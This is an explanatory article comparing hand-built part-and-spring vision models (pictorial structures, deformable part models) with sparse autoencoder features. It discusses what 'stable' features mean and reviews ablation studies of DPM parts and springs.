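# What part-and-spring vision models teach about checking the stability of learned representations

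## Hand-built part models, learned features and what "stable" can mean

Part-and-spring models, or pictorial structures, are computer vision models that describe an object as a small number of parts with flexible connections between them. A face, for example, is described as two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each with its own local template, connected by "springs" that let the parts shift a little from one face to the next. Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager proposed the idea in 1973. To find a face in a photograph, a program searches for the placement of all the parts with the lowest total penalty. Each part adds a penalty when it fits the image badly at its position, and each spring adds one when it stretches. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher took up the idea again some thirty years later in *Pictorial Structures for Object Recognition*. They used example images to learn the templates, the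 spring penalties and which parts to connect, all of which earlier designers had set by hand. The designer still chose the parts. The deformable part model (DPM) of 2008 to 2010, a later detector in the same family, adds up template scores and subtracts a learned penalty for each displaced part.

Anyone can open a hand-built part model and read what each part is meant to represent. Deep neural networks, which have since replaced part models in most vision work, have no labelled parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and that the network learns its capabilities without anyone having to understand the mechanism. Researchers at first hoped to treat each neuron as a part and ask what it responds to, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they use a second tool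 to extract candidate parts from the trained network. They then have to ask whether a part found this way belongs to the network or was produced by the extraction, which the builder of a 1973 face model did not have to ask.

### From activations to a dictionary of features

An activation is the number a unit of a network produces for a given input, and the activations at one layer together form a vector. Vision networks such as DINOv2 divide an image into a grid of patches and compute one vector per patch at every layer, plus one for the whole image. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 257 such vectors at each layer. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers propose as something the network represents. On this view, the network represents a beak in a patch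 by adding a particular direction to that patch's vector, and it adds more of that direction when the evidence is stronger. A network may also represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, as long as only a few are present at once, so the tool that extracts features must be able to find more directions than there are dimensions.

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in the usual form. For an activation vector $h$,

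$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It computes one weighted sum per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero. The result $z$ is the sparse code, a list with one entry per feature and zeros almost everywhere. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in the code and adds up the results. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

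$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i,$$

where the first term measures how badly the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ misses $h$, and the second charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength.

Take an activation vector of three numbers, $h = (3, 4, 0.2)$, and a dictionary of four directions, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Suppose the encoder's four sums are −1, −2, −0.3 and 5. After $\sigma$ the code is $(0,0,0,5)$, and with a decoder bias of zero the reconstruction is $5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0)$. The squared error is 0.04. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the sparsity penalty is 2.5, so the loss is 2.54. The code $(3, 4, 0.2, 0)$ would reconstruct the vector exactly, but its entries add up to 7.2, so its loss is 3.6. Training therefore favours the one-feature code despite its small error. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest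 entries of the code. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant, called TopK.

The example also shows where instability can come from. A dictionary that lacked the fourth direction would describe the same vector with the first two, and we can't tell from the vector alone which description the network itself uses. The dictionary a training run produces depends partly on its seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. The resulting dictionaries only partly overlapped. They attribute this to the loss having many local optima, with different starting points leading to different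 ones.

### Priors, ground truth, and structure that is designed or used

A prior is an assumption about structure that is built into a model or method before it is given any data. In a pictorial structure, the prior is explicit. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher write it as a probability for each arrangement of the parts, so that, for instance, two connected limbs are more likely to meet at some angles than at others.

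SAEs have priors too, though they are harder to notice. One is the preference for sparse codes, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) identify another in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The SAE loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling an image's patches along with their codes leaves the total unchanged. The loss thus treats neighbouring patches as unrelated, although a wing or a beak usually covers several of them. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this is one reason SAEs often split one visual concept over several features, each with holes in the region it should cover. When they added terms that take account of neighbouring patches, the features they extracted covered whole regions more often, though fine detail was reconstructed somewhat less well. They used the same frozen DINOv2 network throughout, so the features an SAE finds depend on its prior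 as well as on the network.

Ground truth means an answer known independently of the method under test. Nobody has it for the features of a trained network. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, created ground truth by generating artificial data. They drew 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space and mixed three at a time, so they knew exactly which dictionary an SAE ought to find. Human labels are a more limited kind of ground truth. Annotators who mark the beak in every photograph establish where the beaks are, but not whether a network represents beaks.

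Designed structure is what the builder wrote into a system, and used structure is what the system's output depends on. A beak part in a bird detector is designed but not used if its template responds so weakly that deleting it changes no detection. Trained networks often use structure that no one designed. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. To find out what a system uses, researchers intervene on it. In an ablation, for example, Li subtracts a single feature's contribution from every patch, runs the remaining layers on the result, and measures how the output changes.

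### Four questions behind "is it stable?"

Suppose an SAE trained on bird photographs learns a feature, and the image patches that activate it most strongly all seem to show beaks. The question "Is this beak feature stable?" can mean at least four things, and each may have a different answer.

Run stability is agreement between the features found in independently started training runs. Because an SAE stores its features in no particular order, researchers first have to match them across runs, usually by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when they point the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues define the stability of a feature as the probability that another run contains a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than unrelated directions usually are, because in a space of several hundred dimensions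 they are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Part consistency is the degree to which a feature marks the same object part in different images. Huang, Xue and colleagues measure it in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) for image classifiers that compare image regions with learned "prototypes" of object parts. They find where each prototype responds most strongly in a photograph and look up which labelled part is there.

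The beak feature can easily pass the test across runs and fail this one. Suppose its direction actually tracks thin, red things. Such patches are common in the photographs, so the direction appears in every run. The feature marks the long red beak on an oystercatcher, but it marks the feet on a pigeon, whose beak is dark. The opposite is also possible. One run may contain a feature that marks the beak on every bird, while the next run has no counterpart because it splits the same patches between a feature for hooked beaks and one for straight beaks.

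Two features can match perfectly in direction and still be active on different inputs, because the decoder holds the direction and the encoder determines when the feature is active. Li showed this with altered copies of SAEs that kept every direction but reassigned the encoder's weights among the features. Matching by direction was still perfect, yet ablating a matched feature never reproduced the effect of ablating the original. This mismatch may be much smaller in ordinary SAEs, since Lim and colleagues found that, in the language models they studied, features matched by direction mostly responded to the same words.

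Perturbation stability concerns one image at a time. It is the degree to which a feature marks the same part after the image is slightly changed. Huang and colleagues add either random noise or adversarial noise, which an algorithm computes specifically to disturb the prototype's response, and check whether the prototype still lands on the same part. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, from *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024)

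A later design outperformed earlier ones on both the perturbation and consistency scores, with several underlying image networks. A single feature can still pass one test and fail the other. For example, noise leaves a pigeon's feet red, so a feature that detects thin, red parts stays on the feet and passes the perturbation test, but it fails on consistency across birds.

Stability can also mean that a feature survives changes in the analyst's settings, above all the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The larger dictionaries contained some features that the smaller ones had missed, and others that divided much the same information differently. Sometimes a broad feature splits into narrower ones, as "beak"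 might into "hooked beak" and "straight beak". Sometimes the broad feature remains but stops responding to part of its concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that this happens because activating a general and a specific feature together raises the sparsity penalty.

Features can also merge as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues give the example of images with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own feature, so it needs only one active feature per image, which the sparsity penalty favours. A large enough dictionary might likewise hold "yellow beak" and "black beak" but no feature for beaks in general. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise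 trying several. The features also depend on the data used to train the SAE. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs that lacked good features for refusing harmful requests when trained on general text, but had them when trained on chats.

### Why stability is evidence but not proof

Run stability is worth taking seriously because a new seed changes the random starting point but not the data or the network, so a feature that depended on that starting point should seldom return. Song and colleagues argue on this basis that a feature that keeps emerging is more likely to reflect the data than the chance effects of one run. Their tests on artificial data support this argument, since agreement between runs rose together with recovery of the true directions. However, they gave the TopK SAEs in those tests the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which no one knows for a real network.

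Recurrence cannot rule out a cause that all the runs share, such as their loss or training data. Even if a network stores colour and shape separately, the loss still pushes every run with a large dictionary to learn "blue square", so the feature may return with each new seed. Its recurrence would then be evidence about the loss more than about the network. A recurring feature may also correspond to something in the activations that later layers ignore.

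A failure to recur also doesn't show that a feature is worthless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features which do not return individually tend to lie in a subspace that does. Many different pairs of axes describe the same plane equally well, and two runs can similarly learn entirely different features that span the same subspace. Paulo and Belrose found that some features present in only one run had clear and accurate explanations, and they prefer to regard an SAE's output as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model truly uses. But a clear explanation is weak evidence by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights still produced features with plausible explanations.

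Much of this uncertainty would disappear if researchers could look up the right answer. Part-and-spring models seem to offer one, because their builders wrote down the parts, their expected positions and the penalty for moving away from them. Sharkey and colleagues recommend a similar check with small networks whose weights people have set by hand or compiled from a known program. Such a system can serve as an answer key for methods that extract structure only if its output depends on the written parts. If a detector never uses its beak part, a method that overlooks that part has made no mistake. A method must also not score well merely because it shares a prior with the system. An SAE that recovers sparse, independent parts from a system built from such parts may do much worse on a network that learned its own.

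## How a part-and-spring model works and what can be read from it

A part model can serve as an answer key only for the questions that its formula settles. For a pictorial structure the formula is short. The object has $n$ parts, and a configuration $L = (l_1, \dots, l_n)$ gives each part a location in the image. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher define the best match as

$$L^* = \arg\min_L \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(l_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} d_{ij}(l_i, l_j) \right).$$

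Here $m_i(l_i)$ is the penalty for a poor fit between part $i$ and the image at $l_i$, and the deformation cost $d_{ij}$ is the penalty for stretching the spring between parts $i$ and $j$. $E$ is the set of pairs of parts joined by a spring. The whole sum is the energy of the configuration. The spring penalties usually depend only on where the parts lie relative to each other, so a face in the corner of a photograph has the same spring penalty as the same face in the middle.

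The program minimises the whole sum at once, so a clear nose and mouth can make up for an eye that matches poorly. Many other part-based systems first located one distinctive part and then searched for the rest, which worked badly when something covered that first part. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher tested a model with five parts: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. It placed all five sensibly when up to two were hidden, but failed when three were. The springs alone determine the position of a hidden eye, so a location from the model is not evidence that the part is visible.

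The spring costs encode the model's prior over arrangements. If $m_i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the image given the part's location, and $d_{ij}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the relative position, then the lowest-energy configuration is the most probable one. A spring with a quadratic cost corresponds to a Gaussian distribution of relative positions, and a stiffer spring corresponds to a narrower distribution. Researchers can therefore compare a spring with data by measuring how much the distance between two parts varies in photographs.

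### Why a tree of springs allows an exact search

A part may have hundreds of thousands of possible locations. With five parts and 100,000 locations each, there are $10^{25}$ configurations, far too many to try one by one. If the springs may connect the parts in any pattern, finding the best configuration is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

It becomes manageable when the springs form a tree, a pattern without closed loops. Suppose that the nose is the root of the tree and that a spring connects it to each of the other four parts. Once the nose has a location, the best place for the left eye no longer depends on where the mouth is. The program can therefore compute, for each part $j$ at the end of a branch and each location $l_i$ of its neighbour,

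$$B_j(l_i) = \min_{l_j} \big( m_j(l_j) + d_{ij}(l_i, l_j) \big),$$

and store the result in a table along with the location that achieved it. In a deeper tree, a part adds the tables of the parts below it to its own mismatch before the program computes its table in turn. At the root, the program picks the location with the lowest total and then looks up the stored choices back down the branches. This is dynamic programming, and it finds the true minimum without a starting guess. An additional spring between the two eyes would break it, because neither eye's best location would then depend on the nose alone.

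Filling in one table the obvious way means comparing every location of one part with every location of the other, or $10^{10}$ comparisons for 100,000 locations. The difficulty of matching is part of the reason why pictorial structures saw little use for years, according to *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures*. A generalised distance transform removes most of the work when the springs are quadratic. In one dimension it is

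$$D_f(p) = \min_q \big( (p-q)^2 + f(q) \big),$$

where $f(q)$ is the mismatch at position $q$. In *Distance Transforms of Sampled Functions* (2012), Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher draw this as a row of parabolas, one rising from each position $q$ with its lowest point at height $f(q)$. The transform at $p$ is the height of the lowest parabola above $p$. Because all the parabolas have the same shape, any two of them cross exactly once. The algorithm adds them from left to right and drops any that is no longer the lowest anywhere. Each parabola enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of positions. For an image, the program transforms the columns first and then the rows of the result.

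Suppose five neighbouring positions have mismatches 5, 1, 6, 7 and 2. Only the parabolas from the second and fifth positions are ever lowest at a grid position, and they cross between the third and the fourth. The transform is 2, 1, 2, 3, 2. The good match at the second position lowers the values at its neighbours, subject to a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) treats the operation as a generalised form of max pooling, a standard neural-network layer.

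An exact search also makes the model easier to interpret. An approximate search may return an odd placement because it missed one with lower energy. In a tree model, the search finds the placement with the lowest energy, up to the spacing of the grid, so an odd placement must come from the templates, the springs or the image.

### The deformable part model in full

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, turned the pictorial structure into a detector that learns its templates and springs from photographs with a box around each object. They used scores instead of costs, so the best configuration has the highest total.

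The detector works on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe edges, rather than on raw pixels. To compute them, it measures how strongly and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel. It then divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and adds up the edge strength in each cell, separately for each range of directions. It scales these totals by the edge energy in the surrounding blocks of cells, so that a change in contrast has little effect, and caps large values. Each cell ends up with 31 numbers. Eighteen record directions and distinguish a step from dark to light from the reverse, nine record directions without that distinction, and four record the overall edge energy nearby. On colour photographs, the program uses whichever colour channel changes most at each pixel and does not record which one it was, so no part of the model can be a detector of red things,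 whatever its training data contained.

A filter is a rectangular array of weights, with 31 weights for each cell it covers. Its response at a position is the sum of each weight multiplied by the corresponding feature there. An earlier detector by Dalal and Triggs used a single filter for the entire object. The DPM keeps this whole-object filter, called the root, and adds smaller part filters that work on features at twice the resolution. In a face model, the root could pick up the outline of the head while the parts pick up the eyes, nose and mouth. To find objects of different sizes, the program repeats the search on copies of the image at many scales.

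Each part $i$ has a filter $F_i$, an anchor $v_i$, which is a position relative to the root, and four deformation coefficients $d_i$. If $p_0$ is the location of the root and $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are those of the parts, then

$$\text{score}(p_0, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} F_i \cdot \phi(H, p_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot (dx_i,\, dy_i,\, dx_i^2,\, dy_i^2) + b.$$

Here $\phi(H, p_i)$ stands for the features under filter $i$, and $b$ is a constant. The displacement of a part from its anchor is

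$$(dx_i, dy_i) = (x_i, y_i) - \big( 2(x_0, y_0) + v_i \big),$$

where the factor of 2 converts the root's coordinates to the finer grid of the parts.

The last two coefficients in $d_i$ set the spring's horizontal and vertical stiffness, and the first two shift its resting point. Horizontally, the penalty $d_{i1}\,dx + d_{i3}\,dx^2$ is lowest at $dx = -d_{i1}/(2d_{i3})$, which is the anchor only if $d_{i1}$ is zero. With $d_{i1} = -0.1$ and $d_{i3} = 0.05$, the penalty is lowest one cell to the right of the anchor, where it is −0.05 and so slightly raises the score. A part's resting point therefore depends on the coefficients as well as the anchor. Because $d_i$ has no coefficient for the product of $dx$ and $dy$, a spring cannot be loose along one diagonal and stiff along the other.

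Every spring connects a part to the root, forming a star, the simplest kind of tree. Once the root has a position, the program can place each part separately with a distance transform. No spring connects two parts to each other, so the formula has no term for the distance between them. If both wheels of a bicycle move outwards, the model penalizes each wheel's movement but adds no further penalty for the longer gap between them.

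One star cannot describe a bicycle both from the side and from the front, so Felzenszwalb and colleagues combine several stars, called components, each with its own root, parts, springs and constant $b$. The score at a position is the highest score that any component gets there. In their experiments, each class had two components with six parts each. In the bicycle model, one component came to cover side views, and the other came to cover frontal and nearly frontal views.

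### One part, worked through

In this invented example, a part has a response of 0.5 at its anchor and 0.9 at an offset of (2, 1), two cells across and one down. The spring subtracts 0.05 times the squared distance from the anchor, measured in cells, so its coefficients are (0, 0, 0.05, 0.05). The squared distance to the offset is $4 + 1 = 5$, so the deformation penalty is 0.25 and the net score there is $0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$. This is higher than the 0.5 at the anchor, so the model places the part at the offset and adds 0.65 to the total score.

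Now suppose the strong response is at (4, 0). The squared distance is 16, so the penalty is 0.8 and the part would add only 0.1 there. The model leaves the part at its anchor, where it adds 0.5, even though the image matches the part's filter better four cells away.

In the table, the image feature that gives the same part its response of 0.9 moves sideways from the anchor. When the feature is away from the anchor, the response at the anchor is 0.5.

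| Displacement in cells | Net score at the feature | Chosen placement | Contribution of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | anchor | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | feature | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | feature | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | anchor | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | anchor | 0.50 |

The contribution first falls quadratically, losing 0.05 with the first step and 0.15 with the second. In this example, another placement scores higher once the feature has moved more than $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, cells, and moving it further makes no difference. The spring's stiffness determines how steeply the contribution falls, and the point where it stops falling depends on both the stiffness and what else is in the image.

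This prediction distinguishes the model from other detectors. A rigid template's response falls as soon as the feature leaves its place, at a rate that depends on the image and the template. A detector that only checks whether the feature is present somewhere would give the same score throughout. The prediction applies only to the part's own contribution to the score. In a real photograph, moving a wheel also changes the edges under the root filter and may bring new edges into view, so the total score may not follow the same curve.

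### What can be read from the model, and what cannot

For any detection, the program can report which component scored highest, where it placed each part, and how much each filter response and spring penalty contributed. The score is exactly the sum of these contributions. The spring coefficients also give the penalty for displacements that never occurred in any photograph, and the table of responses shows how much higher the best placement scored than the next best. None of this requires a separate extraction tool such as an SAE.

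The formula does not establish whether "part 3" is a wheel. The number 3 is an index, and the training photographs had boxes around whole objects but no marks on their parts. If we draw the filter's weights as a pattern of edges, a viewer may recognise an arc, but this is an interpretation, just like the label "beak" on an SAE feature. Testing it would require measuring part consistency on photographs with marked wheels.

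Felzenszwalb and colleagues found that one component of their cat model represented a face, which nobody had planned. In many of their training photographs, only the cat's face was visible. The component also explained a weakness of the detector, which often put a box around the face when the correct answer was a box around the whole animal. The 20 highest-scoring false detections of cats were all faces. The formula treats all components alike, so the researchers learned what this one represented by looking at the model and its detections.

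A large contribution also doesn't show that a part matters. If a part adds 0.6 to the score of every window, with or without a bicycle in it, the part does nothing to separate bicycles from background. Experiments such as those in *How important are Deformable Parts in the Deformable Parts Model?* (2012) are needed to test whether the parts of real DPMs improve detection.

Some regularities in a trained model were imposed by its designers. Felzenszwalb and colleagues required their models to be symmetric, so a part to the left of the centre line always has a mirror image on the right. They also kept the coefficients of the squared terms above 0.01 to prevent springs from becoming too flat. Matching parts and springs that are never completely loose are therefore not evidence about bicycles or people.

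### Learning parts that nobody has labelled

To train a DPM, the program must find good filters without knowing where the parts are, and it must find the parts without having good filters. It uses a latent support vector machine (latent SVM). An ordinary support vector machine is a linear classifier whose training pushes positive examples above a score of 1 and negative ones below −1. In the latent version, each example $x$ also has unknown values $z$, which here are the component, the location of the root and the locations of the parts. The classifier always uses the best of them,

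$$f_\beta(x) = \max_z \beta \cdot \Phi(x, z),$$

where $\beta$ is the list of all filter weights, deformation coefficients and constants, and $\Phi(x,z)$ holds the matching features. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i f_\beta(x_i)\big),$$

with $y_i = 1$ for an object and $y_i = -1$ for background. The first term keeps the weights small, and the second charges for every example on the wrong side of its margin.

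Felzenszwalb and colleagues call this problem semi-convex. A convex function has no separate valleys, so a descent from any starting point reaches the lowest value. The charge for background examples is convex, but the charge for objects is not. A toy case with a single weight $\beta$ shows why. Let one example have two possible placements, with feature values $+1$ and $-1$. The classifier takes the better one, so $f_\beta(x) = |\beta|$. If the example is background, the charge is $1 + |\beta|$, which has a single lowest point at zero. If it is an object and $C = 2$, the whole objective is

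$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + 2\max(0,\, 1 - |\beta|),$$

which has two equally deep valleys, at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, and a ridge between them.

Training alternates between two steps. The first uses the current weights to choose the best placement in each object example. The second holds those placements fixed and finds new weights, which is a convex problem. In the toy case, starting at $\beta = 0.1$ selects the first placement and leads to $\beta = 1$, and the next round selects the same placement. Starting at $\beta = -0.1$ leads to $\beta = -1$, which has the same objective value. In a bicycle detector, the same part could in principle learn to match the front wheel from one starting point and the saddle from another.

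Neither step makes the objective worse, but the procedure is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, as *Spotlight the Negatives* (2015) also notes. In *Generalized Majorization-Minimization*, Naderi, He and colleagues (2015) call such methods "sticky" because each round chooses placements that suit the previous weights and then fits new weights to those placements, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones. They propose allowing other placements, even random ones, provided that an upper bound on the objective keeps falling. In tests on clustering and image classification, their method depended less on the starting point and found better solutions. Felzenszwalb is a co-author, so the problem was familiar to the DPM's developers.

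DPM training addresses this problem by choosing the starting point carefully. The program first sorts the training boxes by aspect ratio and divides them into equal groups, one per component. It trains a root filter for each group with an ordinary support vector machine, then retrains the roots together. Next it places six parts on each root, one at a time, where the positive weights not yet covered by a part are strongest. Each part filter starts as an enlarged copy of the piece of root beneath it, with deformation coefficients of (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1). The parts therefore start where the root filter gives edges the most weight, whether or not those places match parts of the object that people have names for.

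Some steps in the procedure are random, such as the selection of background windows, but the rule for placing parts is not. Two runs on the same photographs should therefore start with very similar parts and may well end with similar ones. Their agreement would then come largely from the placement rule they share.

### What changes when the parts have labels

Labels remove most of this difficulty. For their face model, Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher marked the five parts in 20 photographs, and the program produced more examples by rotating and resizing them. The program computes each part's appearance from averages and variances at the marked points, and each possible spring from the average and spread of the relative positions. It then selects the tree of springs that makes the marked positions most probable. The method needs no starting guess, and the same photographs with the same marks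 give the same model. The labels also fix which part each number refers to, so part 3 is the nose if the annotators marked noses as part 3.

The approach also works with discriminative training. In *Articulated Human Detection with Flexible Mixtures-of-Parts*, Yang and Ramanan place parts at labelled body joints and use the same kind of quadratic springs. Their training problem is convex because it has no hidden variables. The photographs came without labels for limb orientation, so Yang and Ramanan derived these labels by grouping the relative positions of neighbouring joints. They also tried treating the labels as latent and updating them during training, but the labels hardly changed, and the model located 72.9% of joints correctly with the updates and 73.4% without them.

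However, their results suggest that interpreting parts one at a time can be misleading. When they trained each filter separately and combined the filters afterwards, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.8%. A forearm consists mainly of two parallel edges, which are also common in backgrounds. A filter trained together with the others only has to work in places where the rest of the body fits as well. Its weights therefore depend on the other filters, and it may be a poor detector of forearms on its own.

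Labelling also has drawbacks. It takes time, and annotators may choose parts that are of little use for detection, which Felzenszwalb and colleagues give as a reason for letting the program find its own. Azizpour and Laptev, in *Object Detection Using Strongly-Supervised Deformable Part Models*, tried a compromise on six kinds of animal. They labelled up to nine parts per animal, which took about eight hours per class, and let the program move each part as long as it still overlapped its label sufficiently. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector ranks correct detections above false ones. The standard DPM scored 23.5. Using the labels only to group the training images by pose at the start raised the score to 26.4, and using them to guide the parts as well raised it to 28.3. The first gain suggests that the standard starting point leads to a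 worse solution than necessary, although the grouping also used information that the standard DPM lacked.

When Azizpour and Laptev fixed the parts exactly at their labelled positions during training, the score dropped from 28.3 to 13.5, so the positions people mark are evidently not the best ones for detection. Their training penalised only low scores for the whole animal, not misplaced parts, so a part could drift from its label or lose its influence. On test photographs, their final model placed the head part correctly on 65.7% of visible horse heads. It placed the tail part correctly on only 0.9% of visible dog tails, even though that part had been trained on labelled tails.

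## Whether the designed parts and springs do the work

The model still includes the dog-tail part that almost never landed on a tail, and only an experiment can show whether the detector would be worse without it. Between 2008 and 2015, several groups removed, replaced or restricted pieces of the DPM and measured how its accuracy changed. Their conclusions differ, partly because they compared different things.

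### What the first DPM gained from its parts

Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan ran the first of these tests on their original DPM of 2008. In *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, they trained several versions to find people in photographs from the 2006 PASCAL object detection challenge. They measured average precision, the single-class version of the score described above. A detector with only a root filter, equivalent to the one by Dalal and Triggs, scored 18 out of 100. The score rose to 24 when training could choose the root's exact position and scale in each example, and to 34 with deformable parts. The best earlier result on this test was 19.

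The increase from 24 to 34 combines the effects of the parts' finer resolution, their freedom to move and the spring penalty. Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained further versions that help separate these effects. The detector scored 27 with the parts fixed, so finer resolution accounts for about three of the ten points. The score was 33 when each part could move by up to one cell without penalty. It was 31 with free movement of up to two or three cells, and 34 with a limit of two cells and a learned quadratic penalty.

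So most of the gain came from letting the parts move at all. The spring added three points over free movement within the same range, but only one point over a tighter limit with no spring. A one-point difference on a single class is weak evidence that a quadratic penalty is better than a hard limit.

The root and the parts are also partly redundant. The full model scored 34 and a model with parts but no root scored 29, so removing the root lowered the score by five points, while removing the parts lowered it by ten. Each drop measures only what a piece adds when the rest of the model is already there. The two drops add up to 15, but a detector with neither piece would find nothing and lose all 34 points, so the drops can't be each piece's share of the score.

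### Subcategories in place of springs

Later DPMs had more components. In *How important are Deformable Parts in the Deformable Parts Model?*, Divvala, Efros and Hebert examined a release with six per class, a left-facing and a right-facing version for each of three groups based on the aspect ratio of the training boxes. They replaced these with 15 subcategories found by k-means clustering, which groups examples with similar features, such as horses in similar poses. Mean average precision on the 20 classes of PASCAL 2007 rose from 32.3 to 34.6.

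They then switched off the deformations in both models. Each component kept its fine-resolution features, but in one rigid template instead of movable parts.

| Model | With deformable parts | Without deformations |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPM, 6 components | 32.3 | 27.3 |
| 15 appearance-based subcategories | 34.6 | 30.9 |

Divvala and colleagues emphasise that their new model without deformations scores 30.9, close to the original DPM's 32.3. Deformable parts helped with some classes, including people and sofas, but dining tables and sheep did better without them. The researchers conclude that subcategories are as important in practice as deformable parts.

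That comparison changes both the subcategories and the deformations. Within each row of the table, only the deformations change, and the loss is larger, at 5.0 points for the original DPM and 3.7 for the model with 15 subcategories. By this measure, the new subcategories replaced only about a quarter of what the deformations had contributed.

The results for individual classes also depend on which models are compared. Divvala and colleagues list trains among the rigid objects for which deformations bring no improvement, which is true when the rigid model with 15 subcategories is compared with the original DPM. But switching off deformations within the 15-subcategory model lowered the score for trains from 49.7 to 44.6. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 classes, and only birds improved, from 6.6 to 10.8. Cars lost 6.4 points, almost as much as cats, which lost 6.9. A car doesn't bend, but its wheels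 and windows shift in the image as the camera moves around it, and movable parts can probably absorb some of that variation.

The results also depended on how training formed its initial groups. Using more groups based on aspect ratio lowered the mean score by 1.2 points, while using 15 groups based on appearance raised it by 2.3. Someone who tried only the first method might have concluded that extra components were useless. Different random starts of the clustering made little difference to the final accuracy, but the subcategories themselves may still have differed.

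### Why springs and subcategories overlap

Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, show that a DPM is itself a very large set of rigid templates. Once every part has a fixed position, the part filters add up to a single template, and the spring penalties add up to a constant. If $z$ is an arrangement of the parts, the score of an image $I$ is

$$S(I) = \max_z \big[\, w(z) \cdot \phi(I) + b(z) \,\big],$$

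where $w(z)$ is the template assembled from the part filters, $\phi(I)$ holds the image features, and $b(z)$ is the score from the springs. A detector with 15 rigid subcategories has the same form, but chooses among only 15 templates. The models that Zhu and colleagues studied had about $10^{20}$ possible arrangements.

The DPM has two advantages over a list of separately trained templates. Its templates share part filters, so bicycles in many poses can all help train the same wheel filter. It can also assemble templates for arrangements that never occurred in training. To separate these advantages, Zhu and colleagues built an "exemplar part model", which shares filters in the same way but allows only the arrangements found in the training images.

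| Test | Separate rigid templates | Exemplar part model | Full DPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses, parts found by the program | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| Faces, parts found by the program | 76 | 78.5 | 79 |
| Faces, parts labelled by people | 76 | 85 | 91 |

When the program found its own parts, sharing filters produced nearly all of the gain. Forming new arrangements added almost nothing, as long as the training set contained about a thousand arrangements. With labelled facial landmarks and a tree of springs, new arrangements added another six points. How much flexible springs matter therefore depends on which parts they connect and how, so a test result for one DPM may not hold for another.

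Subcategories also have limits as a substitute. The accuracy of separate templates levelled off at around ten templates with about 100 training examples each. Zhu and colleagues extended the curve for faces and estimated that separate templates would need ten billion training examples to match the DPM with labelled parts. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the 900 faces they had, but it suggests that more data alone would not close the gap.

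### People in place of pipeline stages

In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) looked for the stage of a part-based detector with the most room for improvement. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, take over individual stages. The test images were 50 photographs from INRIA, a pedestrian dataset, and 100 from PASCAL 2007.

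For part detection, ten workers saw each small patch, in random order, and classified it as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, another body part or no person. For the spatial stage, workers saw coloured marks in place of the photograph, with a different colour for each kind of detected part. They studied examples with and without people, then judged whether the marks in a window formed a person. Parikh and Zitnick could then combine human part detection with a machine's springs, or a machine's part detection with human spatial judgement.

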